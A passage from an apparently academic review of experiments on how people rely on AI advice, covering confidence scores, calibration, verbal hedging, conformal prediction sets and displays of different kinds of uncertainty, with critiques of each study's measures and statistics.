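### How experiments measure reliance

In a common design, participants answer a question, see the AI's answer and then give a final answer. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) used this design with 50 people who had no training in diagnosing skin cancer. Each person looked at 15 photographs, three of melanomas and 12 of harmless moles. The AI classified 12 of the 15 photographs correctly.

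The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's. In half of the 750 decisions, however, the participant's first answer already matched, and people changed such answers only six times. Agreement therefore overstates the AI's influence. The switch rate counts only the disagreements and measures how often people adopt the AI's answer. Adopting a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice:

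Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who moves from 40 to 50 after seeing an AI estimate of 60 has a weight of 0.5.

Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct outputs and reject wrong ones. In the skin cancer experiment, the AI was right in 289 of the 375 disagreements. Participants switched to its answer in 46 (53%) of the 86 cases where it was wrong. The change in their overall accuracy implies that they also switched in about 52% of the cases where it was right, so they were about as likely to follow wrong advice as correct advice.

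Their accuracy still rose from 53% to 67%, because the AI was right in most disagreements. Tossing a coin to decide whether to follow the AI in each disagreement would have raised it by almost exactly as much. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that people relied on the AI appropriately.

| Way of deciding | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants alone | 53% |
| Participants with the AI | 67% |
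| Always following the AI | 80% |
| Choosing correctly in every disagreement | 91% |

### Why more trust is not a success in itself

A display that makes people trust an AI more helps them only if the extra trust goes to correct outputs. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) discusses an earlier experiment on detecting deception, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. Showing people the AI's predictions, its accuracy or explanations made them accept more of its answers, right or wrong. Their decisions improved, but anything that increased acceptance would have improved them, because the AI was more accurate than they were. With an AI less accurate than its users, the same displays could have made decisions worse. Cao and colleagues mention a finding that people relied more on an AI whenever they saw a figure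 for its accuracy, even if the figure was 50% on a two-option task.

Users' confidence can also rise without any gain in accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's prediction and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although their confidence had increased. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have been right much more often if they had always followed it. Each additional point of confidence in their own first answer lowered participants' odds of adopting a conflicting one by about 42%. The test statistics imply a sample of only about 27 people.

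*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern among specialists. The study compared ordinary AI support with a system that also explained its diagnoses in dermatological terms. The explanations significantly increased the dermatologists' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses. The study also measured diagnostic accuracy, but its abstract does not report that the explanations improved it. The explanations were not confidence scores, so the result is only indirect evidence of how a score would affect users.

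### The missing benchmark

Accuracy, too, has weaknesses as a measure of good decisions, according to Hullman and colleagues, whose analysis of conformal prediction appeared earlier. A doctor who chooses the most probable diagnosis may be wrong through bad luck, even though nobody could have chosen better from the same information. Accuracy also treats all errors as equally harmful.

The second objection could reverse the conclusion of the skin cancer experiment. In their final answers, participants using the AI mistook 215 harmless moles for cancer and missed 34 melanomas. Over the same 750 decisions, the AI alone would have raised 100 false alarms and missed 50 melanomas. If missing a melanoma is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm, the participants did better than the AI alone, even though their accuracy was 67% and the AI's was 80%. The sample contained only three different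 melanomas, so this is weak evidence about skin cancer screening, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on how the two kinds of error are weighted.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, turn such objections into a standard for claiming that people decided badly. Researchers need to know what an ideally rational person would have done with the information the participants had. That person needs to know the possible outcomes, the available actions and the points for each combination, and needs some way of learning how predictions relate to outcomes, such as past cases with their results. Suppose a study asks people whether to book a flight that an AI expects to be late, without telling them how many points they lose for a delay. One participant may try to avoid every delay while another books any flight that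 will probably be on time. The researchers can't tell which of them made a mistake, because the two are solving different problems.

They applied the standard to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those had given participants enough information in at least one condition. The criticism mainly affects claims that people are biased or irrational. A randomised experiment can still show that one display led to more correct answers than another, even if it can't show how much better people could have done.

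### Experiments with a single score

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked 72 people to predict whether individuals in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight attributes of each person, such as age and occupation, and the share of people with each attribute who earned that much. They gained 5 cents for a correct answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. The AI was correct about 84% of the time. Half of the participants saw its confidence as a frequency, such as being correct for 8 out of 10 similar people.

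The researchers also varied whether participants could see the AI's prediction when deciding whether to hand over the case. Showing confidence made people rely on the AI more when its confidence was high, even when they could not see the prediction. But their decisions did not become more accurate. The researchers suggest that the cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people, in which case someone who rejects an uncertain prediction only replaces it with their own guess.

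*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) did find an improvement, partly on the same census data. In the first experiment, 445 participants predicted income, credit risk or whether a student would pass. Each person judged 40 cases and learned the right answer after each one. One group had no AI, another saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a display of its uncertainty.

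Seeing the AI's prediction raised participants' accuracy by about 1.15 standard deviations, judging by the reported test statistics. The uncertainty display added another 0.27, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). It also brought participants' confidence closer to their accuracy. Only 2 of the 150 people who saw the prediction alone outperformed the AI, as did 7 of the 148 who also saw the uncertainty display. This is unsurprising, since the AI had all the information that the participants had.

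A second experiment, with 600 people, compared four displays. Some showed a single probability and others a range or distribution, drawn either as a needle on a scale or as a pattern of dots. Accuracy was about the same with all four, so the extra detail did not measurably improve it.

The displays in these experiments may have been unusually good. To measure uncertainty, Marusich and colleagues made 100 slightly altered copies of each case and recorded how much the classifier's probability varied. They used the true labels of the test cases to ensure the quality of the result, but those labels would not be available to a system in use. Their check is also weaker evidence than they suggest, because with two labels, a single prediction's squared error is below 0.25 exactly when the true label gets more than half of the probability, which is when the prediction is correct. The almost perfect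 separation they report between correct and wrong predictions at a Brier score of about 0.25 would therefore appear even if the probabilities were badly calibrated.

### Percentages and frequencies

Cao and colleagues tested whether the format of the score matters. Participants saw either no confidence score, the AI's raw confidence, a calibrated percentage, or the calibrated score as frequencies. For a score of 72%, participants who saw frequencies read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar lesions harmless and that 51 of those 72 would actually be harmless.

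When the AI's confidence was shown as a frequency, people switched to its answer more often if the confidence was higher. Their decision to switch was unrelated to the AI's confidence when it was shown as a percentage, whether corrected or uncorrected. Correcting the percentage made no detectable difference, probably because people were not using it.

The frequency format did not reduce over-reliance. Participants who saw it adopted the AI's wrong answer in 12 of 21 disagreements, compared with 8 of 18 for those who saw no score. One reason is that a score cannot help people spot an error when the AI is confident. The AI gave one melanoma a 94% chance of being harmless, although 86% of participants had initially recognised it as cancer. The experiment could also have missed a moderate improvement, because it had only about a dozen people per format and three wrong predictions.

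The benefit may come from exaggerated differences between scores rather than from frequencies as such. The format applies the score twice, since 51 is roughly 72% of 72, although a calibrated 72% already means 72 right out of 100. Squaring the scores this way turns 60% and 95% into 36 and 90 out of 100. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy used a plainer frequency format, and people's reliance also followed the scores, but they did not compare that format with percentages.

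### Overconfident and underconfident AI

Most experiments try to use well-calibrated scores, but *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) deliberately varied the calibration. In its first experiment, 126 people identified the city in a photograph from three options, saw an AI's suggestion with its confidence, and gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. In the table, misuse means relying on wrong advice and disuse means rejecting correct advice. The two rates evidently have different denominators, so they can be compared only within a column.

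| Average confidence | Advice adopted | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | – | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated on average) | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 41% | – | 7.2 points |

Shifting the AI's confidence by ten percentage points in either direction reduced the benefit people gained from the AI by about 40%. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one described its confidence correctly, and most of the others thought it was appropriate.

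In a second experiment, with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, gave them feedback after each practice question and summarised the AI's performance. About three quarters of participants now recognised the miscalibration. But they also trusted the AI's predictions less, although the predictions were as accurate as in the other groups. They could have subtracted ten points from the overconfident AI's scores, or added ten to the underconfident one's, and otherwise treated its advice as before. They followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often but rejected more of its correct advice, and their final accuracy did not significantly improve. It is therefore better to correct the scores before anyone sees them, for instance with temperature scaling, than to warn users that they are miscalibrated.

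### Words instead of numbers

People who use a chatbot usually get a fluent answer with no confidence score, so the wording strongly influences how far they believe it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, asked people how likely a language model's answers were to be right. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately. The experiments measured people's beliefs about the answers and did not test whether better beliefs lead to better decisions.

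In a preregistered experiment reported in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers contained first-person expressions of doubt, such as the one in the title, participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. They seem to have improved because they relied less on its wrong answers, although some over-reliance remained. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

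The experiments show that people can use verbal doubt, but it can help them only if the model expresses it more often with wrong answers than with right ones. If a model hedges everything, people who respond to the hedge will reject correct answers as well. How much verbal doubt helps in practice depends on how well the model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and in most of the tests described earlier it did so only moderately well.

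### Prediction sets

A prediction set offers alternative answers, and its size indicates how uncertain the model is. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered trial to separate these two benefits. Their 450 participants identified everyday objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in online comments, or the type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most probable answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers chose the error rate so that the sets contained the right answer about as often as the lists of three did. The last two columns of the table give the gain in accuracy from conformal sets, in standard deviations.

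| Task | Possible answers | Average set size | Gain over no help | Gain over lists of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 10 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 10 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six differences were statistically significant. Much of the benefit came from sets with a single answer, where people were most accurate. In a follow-up on emotions, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9% when the researchers increased the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77. People shown sets answered clearly faster only on the names task, perhaps because reading and weighing the alternatives takes time.

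Even with the sets, people were less accurate than the model's first choice on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, about eight percentage points more often than people with conformal sets. The trial had no group that saw a single answer with a probability, so it does not show that sets are better than confidence scores.

Participants chose an answer from the conformal set about as often as the stated coverage. On emotions, for example, both were 92%. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the varying size of the sets may help people judge when to trust them. But matching the coverage doesn't show that people use the sets well, because someone who chose an answer outside the set in a random 8% of cases would also match it, and would usually lose accuracy.

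*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal sets against answers shown with probabilities, and its results were less favourable to sets. In the experiment, 600 people each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from about 1,000 labels. They saw no predictions, the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set without probabilities. On ordinary photographs, people shown sets were at best as accurate as people shown the top answer or the top ten. On photographs altered with blur, snow or frost, sets had some advantage, especially when they were small.

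The alterations made the model's top answers less accurate and their probabilities less reliable. The sets kept good coverage, but they grew. Even among ordinary photographs, about 5% had sets of more than 60 labels. Few people will read such a list carefully, whereas Cresswell and colleagues' sets could contain at most 10 or 20 answers. The two experiments' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Varying the size of a short list helped people, but when the model's probabilities were reliable, showing a set did not make up for leaving them out.

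At the end, participants said how much they would pay to use their display again. They offered roughly the same amount for each kind of display and, if anything, undervalued the sets, so their preferences did not reliably show which display had helped them.

### Why a set does not determine the decision

A deeper reason for the mixed results, according to Hullman and colleagues (2025), is that there is no single best way to use a set that gives no probabilities for its members. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has eczema with probability 1/2, psoriasis with probability 1/3 and melanoma with probability 1/6. A system with 95% coverage then returns a set containing psoriasis and melanoma. The table shows three ways to interpret this set. The last row assumes that the doctor remembers the outcomes of many earlier cases with the same set.

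| Interpretation | Eczema | Psoriasis | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the set 95% and keep the original proportions within it | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Treat both members as equally likely | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Use the outcomes of earlier cases | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.07 |

If the doctor refers patients whose chance of melanoma exceeds 10%, the first two interpretations lead to a referral and the third does not. The first also wrongly applies the 95% average to this particular set. The third is the most sound, but few people have seen enough cases to use it.

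Sets suit very cautious decisions better. A doctor can choose the action that would do the least harm in the worst case across the diagnoses in the set, without knowing how likely each diagnosis is. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that this strategy is optimal for certain risk-averse decisions. They also cite interviews in which clinicians described similar uses, such as checking that a set did not contain a condition that would make a treatment dangerous.

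One could also require people to choose from the set. In an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez, which Hullman and colleagues and the image-labelling study both discuss, people were more accurate under this restriction than when they could choose any label. The restriction prevents people from rejecting a set that contains the right answer, but also from correcting one that doesn't.

### When people know something the AI does not

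Organisations often keep a person in charge because that person may have information the AI lacks. A doctor, for example, can talk to a patient and notice things that are not in the record. A confidence score calibrated on the record alone can mislead that doctor, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) argue in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*.

Suppose an AI gives some patients a 60% chance of having a disease and others 70%, and both scores are calibrated. The doctor suspects the disease in half of the patients in each group. The table gives the share who actually have the disease.

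| AI's score | Doctor suspicious | Doctor not suspicious | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 65% | 70% |

Among patients the doctor finds suspicious, those with the lower score have the higher risk. If treatment is worthwhile only when the risk is above 80%, the doctor should treat those who score 0.6 but not those who score 0.7. Hardly anyone would discover this rule, because people naturally assume that a higher score means a higher risk. The earlier calculation, in which a user multiplied the odds, avoided this problem by assuming that the user's evidence was independent of the signals behind the score. Here, the doctor's suspicion is much more informative at one score than at the other.

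Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez propose that, for each level of the person's own confidence, a higher score should never go with a lower probability. They call this alignment and prove that, when it holds, there is an optimal strategy in which the person trusts higher scores more. Calibrating the scores separately at each level of the person's confidence is enough to achieve alignment. In the example, the system would ask for the doctor's impression first and then report 0.9, 0.3, 0.75 or 0.65. To fit such scores, developers need cases in which doctors recorded their opinion before seeing the AI's. They may also need new data for each group of users, because doctors at another clinic may notice different things.

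### Why the results differ

The two census experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy compared 36 people who saw confidence scores with 36 who didn't. If the true benefit was the 0.27 standard deviations that Marusich and colleagues measured, a comparison of that size would detect it only about one time in five, so finding no effect is weak evidence that scores don't help. The larger study's result was only just statistically significant, so the true benefit may also be smaller than 0.27.

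A score may also improve decisions only slightly, even when people use it perfectly. The system in the earlier example is right in 80% of the 800 cases scored 0.9 and in 60% of the 200 cases scored 0.6. If a user deciding between two labels is right 70% of the time at both scores, always following the AI gives an accuracy of 76%. Using the score perfectly means following the AI on the cases scored 0.9 and one's own judgement on those scored 0.6, which gives 78%. Even if every participant did this, an experiment would need about 7,000 decisions per group to detect the difference reliably. If the user were right in fewer than 60% of the low-scored cases, the score would not help, because following the AI would always be best.

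If the same user were right in 90% of the low-scored cases, using the score well would raise accuracy to 82%. This requires users who know the most about the cases the AI handles worst. Volunteers who see the same table of attributes as the AI rarely have that knowledge. Specialists with access to patients may have it, but an experiment that gives them only photographs removes much of that advantage.

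## What people do with several uncertainty signals

Three designs tell people more about a system's uncertainty than a single score does, and they are easy to confuse. An AI that estimates house prices can show one price range and give the reason for its width, such as having seen few similar houses. It can instead show several signals together, such as one rating for gaps in its knowledge and another for the randomness of house prices. Or a system can attach the same kind of score to smaller parts of an output, as AlphaFold does with each residue of a protein. People may respond differently to each design, so an experiment on one is weak evidence about the others.

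### One range, labelled by its cause

*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments on house prices, with 80 people in each. In the first, participants estimated the prices of 12 houses from the number of bedrooms, the number of bathrooms, the living space and the median income in the area. They then saw the AI's price range and could revise their estimate. Half learned that the range reflected "data uncertainty" (aleatoric), and the other half that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). A tutorial explained the term, and participants had to pass a test on it to continue.

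Each range extended between 3% and 90% to either side of its midpoint. Reliance was measured by the weight of advice, with the midpoint as the AI's estimate.

Whether the label should matter depends on what a participant can know. Suppose a price has one part that anyone with enough knowledge could predict and a random part that nobody can. On the predictable part, the AI's errors have variance v_A and the person's have variance v_P, and the two are independent. The random part has variance n. If the person gives the AI's estimate a weight of w and their own 1 − w, the expected squared error is

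w² · v_A + (1 − w)² · v_P + n

This is smallest at w = v_P / (v_A + v_P). The random part drops out because it affects both estimates equally.

For example, suppose the AI is typically off by $50,000, and gaps in a person's knowledge typically cause an error of $60,000. If the AI's error comes entirely from gaps in its knowledge, the best weight on its prediction is 3,600 / (2,500 + 3,600) = 0.59. If knowledge gaps account for $30,000 and randomness for $40,000, the total is still $50,000, because the variances add, but the best weight is 3,600 / (900 + 3,600) = 0.80. People who understand the labels should therefore rely less on an AI that lacks knowledge than on one that is predicting a random outcome, even if the ranges are equally wide. The argument fails if the person knows something that the AI treats as random, such as a fine view that isn't in the data.

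The table shows the average weights implied by the published regression for a narrow and a wide range.

| Participant's first estimate | Label | Weight at 10% uncertainty | Weight at 80% uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the AI's range | Data | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Outside the AI's range | Knowledge | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Inside the AI's range | Data | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Inside the AI's range | Knowledge | 0.29 | 0.25 |

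People whose first estimate was outside the range relied less on the AI when the range was wide. The label had no significant effect. Reliance fell more steeply under the "knowledge" label, as the calculation recommends, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.08). The paper's conclusion still presents this difference as a finding.

Prior beliefs had a much larger effect than the label. Participants whose first estimate was inside the range gave the AI a weight of only about 0.3. Even if they trusted the AI, they had little reason to change their estimate, because the range had no marked midpoint and suggested that their estimate was plausible. Wide ranges contain more first estimates than narrow ones, so an uncertain AI can seem to confirm what people already think.

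The experiment cannot show whether the label would have helped anyone, because Holstein and colleagues simulated the advice. Under both labels, they set the midpoint off from the true price by 0.75 times the stated uncertainty, so a range with 40% uncertainty had a midpoint 30% off. Participants were right to rely less on wide ranges, and ignoring the label did not put them at a disadvantage.

*More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026), a larger experiment in which 240 people predicted health insurance costs, found a difference in the opposite direction. People relied on the AI less when they were shown information about either kind of uncertainty than when they were shown none, and information about uncertainty from randomness in the data reduced their reliance more than information about uncertainty from limited knowledge. By the calculation above, people who can't foresee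 the random part either should reduce their reliance more for uncertainty from limited knowledge.

*Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, describes an experiment with the same task, two-stage design and number of participants. The two papers apparently report the same data, so they count as one experiment. The earlier paper adds that low uncertainty of either kind increased trust compared with predictions alone, so the reduction seems to depend on how much uncertainty people saw.

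### Both kinds of uncertainty at once

In Holstein and colleagues' second experiment, each participant priced 16 apartments. One group saw only the AI's range. The other also saw ratings for data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty, each given as "very low", "low", "high" or "very high". Each person in that group saw all 16 combinations of ratings once.

The two ratings did not significantly change how much people relied on the AI overall. The average weight of advice was 0.48 without them and 0.45 with them (p = 0.315). But with about 40 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a moderate effect.

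Participants who saw the ratings responded to both. The next table shows how much the weight fell compared with a rating of "very low", for participants whose first estimate was outside the range.

| Rating | Data uncertainty | Knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| High | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Very high | −0.27 | −0.24 |

None of the differences between the two columns was significant. The average weight was 0.88 when both ratings were "very low" and 0.18 when both were "very high". In the second case the median was 0, so at least half of the participants ignored the AI completely. A first estimate inside the range again lowered reliance, by 0.38. This effect seemed weaker when knowledge uncertainty was high, but the difference was not significant.

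People thus treated the two ratings as warnings of the same kind. The format may have encouraged this, because each rating compared an apartment only with other apartments on the same kind of uncertainty. "Very high" knowledge uncertainty could therefore stand for fewer dollars than "low" data uncertainty. Participants couldn't tell which kind accounted for more of the range, so they could not have worked out the best weight even if they had understood the principle.

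In an additional analysis, Holstein and colleagues looked only at cases with high or very high uncertainty. People who saw the ratings rejected the advice more often than people who saw only the range. After correction for multiple tests, the difference was significant for data uncertainty (p = 0.026) and just short of significant for knowledge uncertainty (p = 0.053). The researchers interpret this as people evaluating the advice more critically. But they did not measure whether participants' estimates became more accurate, and people can also reject advice too often.

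The simulated ratings also varied independently of each other. Real aleatoric and epistemic estimates are often so closely correlated that a second rating would add little.

### How the AI did on similar cases

Another possible signal is the AI's accuracy on cases like the current one. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this signal with 272 people, who judged whether 40 individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right in 32 of the 40 cases. Participants learned the right answer after each decision and earned a bonus for good results.

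To find similar cases, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict where the AI would be right or wrong. The tree grouped people by attributes such as age and education. Some participants saw the AI's accuracy in the relevant group, for example 82.5%, next to its overall accuracy of 80%. Others saw an ordinary confidence score.

| Display | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
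| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI. The evidence is not strong, because a test of all five groups together fell just short of significance. The similar-cases group beat people who saw only the prediction by 2.5 percentage points, or about one and a half standard errors. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 80%.

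Behzad and colleagues chose incorrect predictions so that half had low scores and half had misleadingly high ones. Their results therefore show how people reacted when the signal itself was wrong. The table gives people's odds of following the AI's advice, relative to those who saw only the prediction.

| AI's prediction | With a confidence score | With accuracy on similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.1 | 2.2 |
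| Wrong, with a low score | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wrong, with a high score | 2.8 | 1.9 |

Both signals helped people reject errors with a low score but made them more likely to accept errors with a high score. If 80% of people would follow a certain wrong prediction shown alone, about 92% would follow it at 2.8 times the odds, and about 88% at 1.9 times the odds. The two signals did not differ significantly for either kind of error. How much such a signal helps therefore depends mainly on how often it is high for wrong outputs.

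*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later article by an overlapping group of researchers, draws recommendations for doctors from what appears to be the same experiment, with 272 participants and five displays. It calls the similar-cases signal especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The 2025 figures do not support this, because in those cases people were more likely to follow the AI when they saw the signal than when they saw only the prediction. An ordinary confidence score also did at least as well as the signal overall. The participants were members of the public who judged incomes, so the results may not carry over to doctors.

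No participant in this experiment saw both signals. A second signal would have helped them little anyway, because Behzad and colleagues picked cases in which the two signals were either both above 80% or both below it. Combining the signals helped Mbacke and colleagues' classifier on some tasks, but it is still unknown whether people can combine them mentally.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a related signal with professionals. Twelve ward managers and four nurses at a German hospital used forecasts of how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. They saw the forecasts alone and with shaded bands for 95% prediction intervals, in either order. They then saw the forecasts with both the bands and a comparison of last month's forecasts with actual outcomes.

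Nearly all participants could name the days on which they needed to change the shift plan, whichever version they used. They were much worse at reading the uncertainty. They found 44% of the days with the least certain forecast of absences when they saw only the bands, and 75% when they could also see the past forecasts. For the days with the most certain forecast of care needs, they found 41% with only the bands and 28% with the past forecasts added, a difference that was not significant. Everyone saw the version with past forecasts last, so practice may explain the improvement on absences.

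The bands lowered participants' confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Confidence was 4.4 with the past forecasts, which did not differ significantly from either other value. Lower confidence can be reasonable when a forecast is uncertain, but it is less reassuring here because many participants had misread the bands.

### A second accuracy figure and explanations

*Why not both?* (2025) added signals one at a time. Its 112 participants judged whether people earned more than $100,000, first alone and then with an AI that was right in 75% of the cases. One group saw only the AI's prediction, and a second also saw the prediction's probability. A third saw both of these and the AI's recall for each income class. The last group saw all of this and two charts showing how much each attribute had influenced the prediction.

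The extra information changed participants' decisions but did not make them more accurate than the probability alone did. When participants were unsure and the AI was confident, those who saw only the probability switched to the AI's answer about equally often whether it predicted a low or a high income. Those who also saw recall switched in 89% of cases if the AI predicted a low income and in 41% if it predicted a high one, because recall was much lower for high incomes.

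That reaction may have been a mistake, because recall is easy to misunderstand. Recall for high incomes is the share of high earners the AI identifies, not the share of its "high income" predictions that are right. Suppose 20 of 100 people are high earners, and the AI identifies 10 of them but also wrongly labels two other people as high earners. Its recall is 50%, but 10 of its 12 "high income" predictions, or 83%, are right. Someone who reads the 50% as the chance that such a prediction is right will reject good advice. The paper describes the figures as success rates of the AI's predictions. When participants switched answers, their new answer was right 67% of the time if they saw only the probability and 58% if they also saw recall, although the researchers did not test this difference.

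People's ratings of their own reliance are consistent with this. Those who saw only the probability said they had relied on the AI more when its confidence was high. In the groups with more information, reported reliance hardly varied with the AI's confidence. *Why not both?* suggests that the error rates made people more cautious about the probabilities. They may also have paid less attention to the probability because they had more to look at.

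Explanations helped people understand the AI. In a test after the main task, 64% of the people who had seen explanations could name the attribute that mattered most for a new prediction, while nobody in the other groups could. They were also better at predicting what the AI would say and which changes would alter its answer. But they were no better at spotting its errors, and when both they and the AI were confident, their accuracy fell slightly after they saw its advice. *Why not both?* also cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations did not improve accuracy further once people could see the AI's confidence. Explanations can be worth showing to people who need to understand or justify a decision, but these experiments give no reason to expect fewer errors from them.

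### Scores for steps and words

For language models, designers can also divide one score among the parts of an answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone read the same answers by GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong, and could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red, with a slider that controlled how many were highlighted.

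| Display | Agreed with the AI | Right answers | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Scores for steps | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Marked words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Marking uncertain words significantly increased people's agreement with the AI. Agreement rose by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so the marking did not help people tell them apart. Because half of the answers were wrong, the equal rise could not make people more accurate.

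Scores for individual steps didn't change how often participants agreed with the AI, but they reduced checking. Participants clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without an uncertainty display, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. The size of the drop in clicks is uncertain, because the paper gives much lower click rates for the same group when it reports right and wrong answers separately. Both the step scores and the single score also made participants less confident in their own answers.

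Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. With 48 people per group and eight questions each, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about ten percentage points or more. The questions were also hard to check. One participant who reported careful searches and high confidence got half of the questions right, which is the score expected from guessing.

The displays differed in more than how finely they divided the answer. The scores for whole answers and for steps came from the model's stated confidence, while the marks on words came from token probabilities. The displays also looked different (a bar, a diagram and coloured text), and only the diagram set out arguments against the main claim. Villavicencio and colleagues defend these differences on the grounds that each level of detail requires its own methods in practice, but nobody can attribute the results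 to the level of detail alone.

The source of the marks matters. Holstein and colleagues report that, in an experiment on code suggestions by Vasconcelos and colleagues, marking the parts likely to be wrong made programmers more efficient, but marks based on the model's generation probabilities brought no benefit. One plausible reason is that a low probability can reflect a choice between equally good options, such as two names for a variable, so programmers would be checking something harmless. The marked words in the medical experiment had the same weakness, so better marks might have produced a better result with the same level of detail.

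### Attention, workload, conflict and reassurance

There is little evidence that several signals overload people, which is the usual explanation for such disappointing results. Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant difference in the time people took, even with the diagram or the marked words, though some participants called the marks "visual noise". They also cite a 2025 study by He and colleagues in which seeing each step of a language model's work made people more critical but overloaded them, and did not improve their decisions. Holstein and colleagues, however, cite work by Padilla and colleagues that found people could process several sources of uncertainty at once. Holstein and colleagues' own participants responded to both ratings, so they were not too overloaded to use them.

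Extra information takes attention away from other material. In the hospital study, participants wore eye-tracking glasses while they decided whether to accept six proposed changes to a shift plan. When each proposal came with a short explanation, the share of time they spent looking at the proposals and explanations rose from 19% to 24%, and the share they spent looking at the plan fell from 73% to 65%. On average, they accepted 4.4 proposals without explanations and 4.5 with them. Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations reduced the need to check the plan. The study did not measure whether the accepted changes were good, so it is equally possible that people checked less than they should have.

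False reassurance fits more of the results than overload does. When words are marked for uncertainty, most of the text stays unmarked, and readers may assume the unmarked words have been verified. Some people seem to have used scores for steps in place of outside checks, and one explained that the tool had already summarised all the key information. In the income experiment, a high score made people more likely to accept a wrong prediction, but this also happens with a single score, so it is not specific to showing several signals. None of the experiments measured reassurance directly, and people who saw scores for steps were less confident, which is evidence against a general feeling of safety.

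Conflict between signals is the least studied explanation, because researchers mostly removed it. Behzad and colleagues matched their two signals, and Villavicencio and colleagues reviewed their answers to avoid obvious contradictions between the displays. *Why not both?* gives some evidence of how people may respond to conflict. When a confident prediction came with a low recall for its class, people often refused to switch, so the low recall seems to have outweighed the high confidence. That caution would be useful if recall predicted errors better than confidence did, but in this case it probably predicted them worse.

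### The comparison that is missing

The table lists what each experiment compared and whether it measured the quality of decisions.

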